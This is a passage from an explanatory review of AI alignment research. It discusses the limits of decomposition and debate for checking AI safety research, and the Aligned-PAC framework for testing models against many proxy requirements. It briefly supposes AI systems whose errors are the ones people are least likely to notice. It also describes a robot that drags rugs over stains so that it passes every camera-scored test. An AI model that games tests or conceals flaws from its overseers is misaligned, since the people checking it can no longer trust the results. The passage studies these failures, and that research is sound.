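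Other proposals divide a hard task into parts that people can check, then combine the verdicts. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) doubts that current versions of these methods, or of debate, would work for deciding whether a new AI system is safe. Some of the parts would still require difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the new system. Dividing the task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper says it is unclear how often this is true for safety research. If the AI systems doing this research are trained on people's approval, their remaining errors will tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice.

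The overall conclusion can also be wrong when every part is sound. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But suppose they all rely on the same assumption and would all miss the flaw if it were false. If the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten miss the flaw is at least 5%. A debate that settled one claim at a time might not reveal this shared risk, because each study's estimate of its own uncertainty could be correct. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more correlated errors than human research, since the systems producing it may share weights and training data.

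This objection is weaker for questions that a single piece of evidence can settle. If one debater claims that a program works and the other finds an input that makes it fail, the judge can check by running the program on that input.

### Testing against many imperfect goals

If no single score captures what a trainer wants, she can use many scores that each capture part of it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, develop this idea in a framework they call Aligned-PAC. It extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory of how many examples a learner needs in order to do well on new examples of the same kind. Aligned-PAC applies the same idea to requirements. Each requirement, which they call a proxy, consists of

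- a loss function, which measures how badly a model does,
- a distribution of situations in which to measure the loss, and
- a threshold for the highest acceptable average loss.

The aim is to minimize the chance that a model fails a requirement drawn at random. A self-driving car, for example, might have one requirement for imitating human drivers on ordinary roads and another for avoiding collisions in hazardous situations. If a trainer averaged the losses, slightly better imitation on ordinary roads could outweigh worse behavior in rare emergencies. Giving each requirement its own threshold prevents this, because imitating people more closely than the threshold requires doesn't further reduce the chance of failure.

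To test a finished model, the trainer draws new requirements and accepts the model only if it passes them all. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1, and she wants at least a 95% chance of rejecting any model that misses the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 1% of requirements. According to one of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorems, 600 requirements with 35 examples each are enough, or 21,000 examples in total. The guarantee holds however the model learned, but if she uses the results to improve the model, she needs new tests.

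They also describe a way to satisfy every requirement used in training. The trainer repeatedly trains a model, giving more weight each time to the requirements that earlier models failed, and the final system picks one of these models at random for each task. The guarantee assumes that some model can meet every requirement with room to spare, and that each round of training finds a nearly optimal model for the current weights. The method can also take a great deal of computation. With 100 requirements, a 5% chance of failure and a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, the theorem requires training about 24,000 models.

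The test results apply to unseen requirements only because the trainer draws the tested ones independently from the same population. If that population leaves out something she cares about, drawing more requirements won't help. For example, if the ceiling camera scores all 600 of the office robot's tests, a robot that drags rugs over stains can pass every one.

Suppose instead that one requirement in 1,000 involves someone lifting the rug. A draw of 600 would include no such requirement about 55% of the time (0.999^600 ≈ 0.55). The 95% guarantee doesn't cover this robot, because it fails only 0.1% of the requirements. The trainer would have to give such cases more weight in the population, which requires recognizing in advance that they matter.

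Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a population of requirements that represents what people want. They suggest that an AI system could propose some, but it might have the same blind spots as the model under test. They also leave open how many training requirements a learner needs before its success extends to unseen ones, except in simple cases such as a finite list of models whose losses the trainer can measure exactly. A large neural network could learn any of many rules that satisfy all the training requirements but differ on the rest, so which one it learns would again depend on inductive bias.
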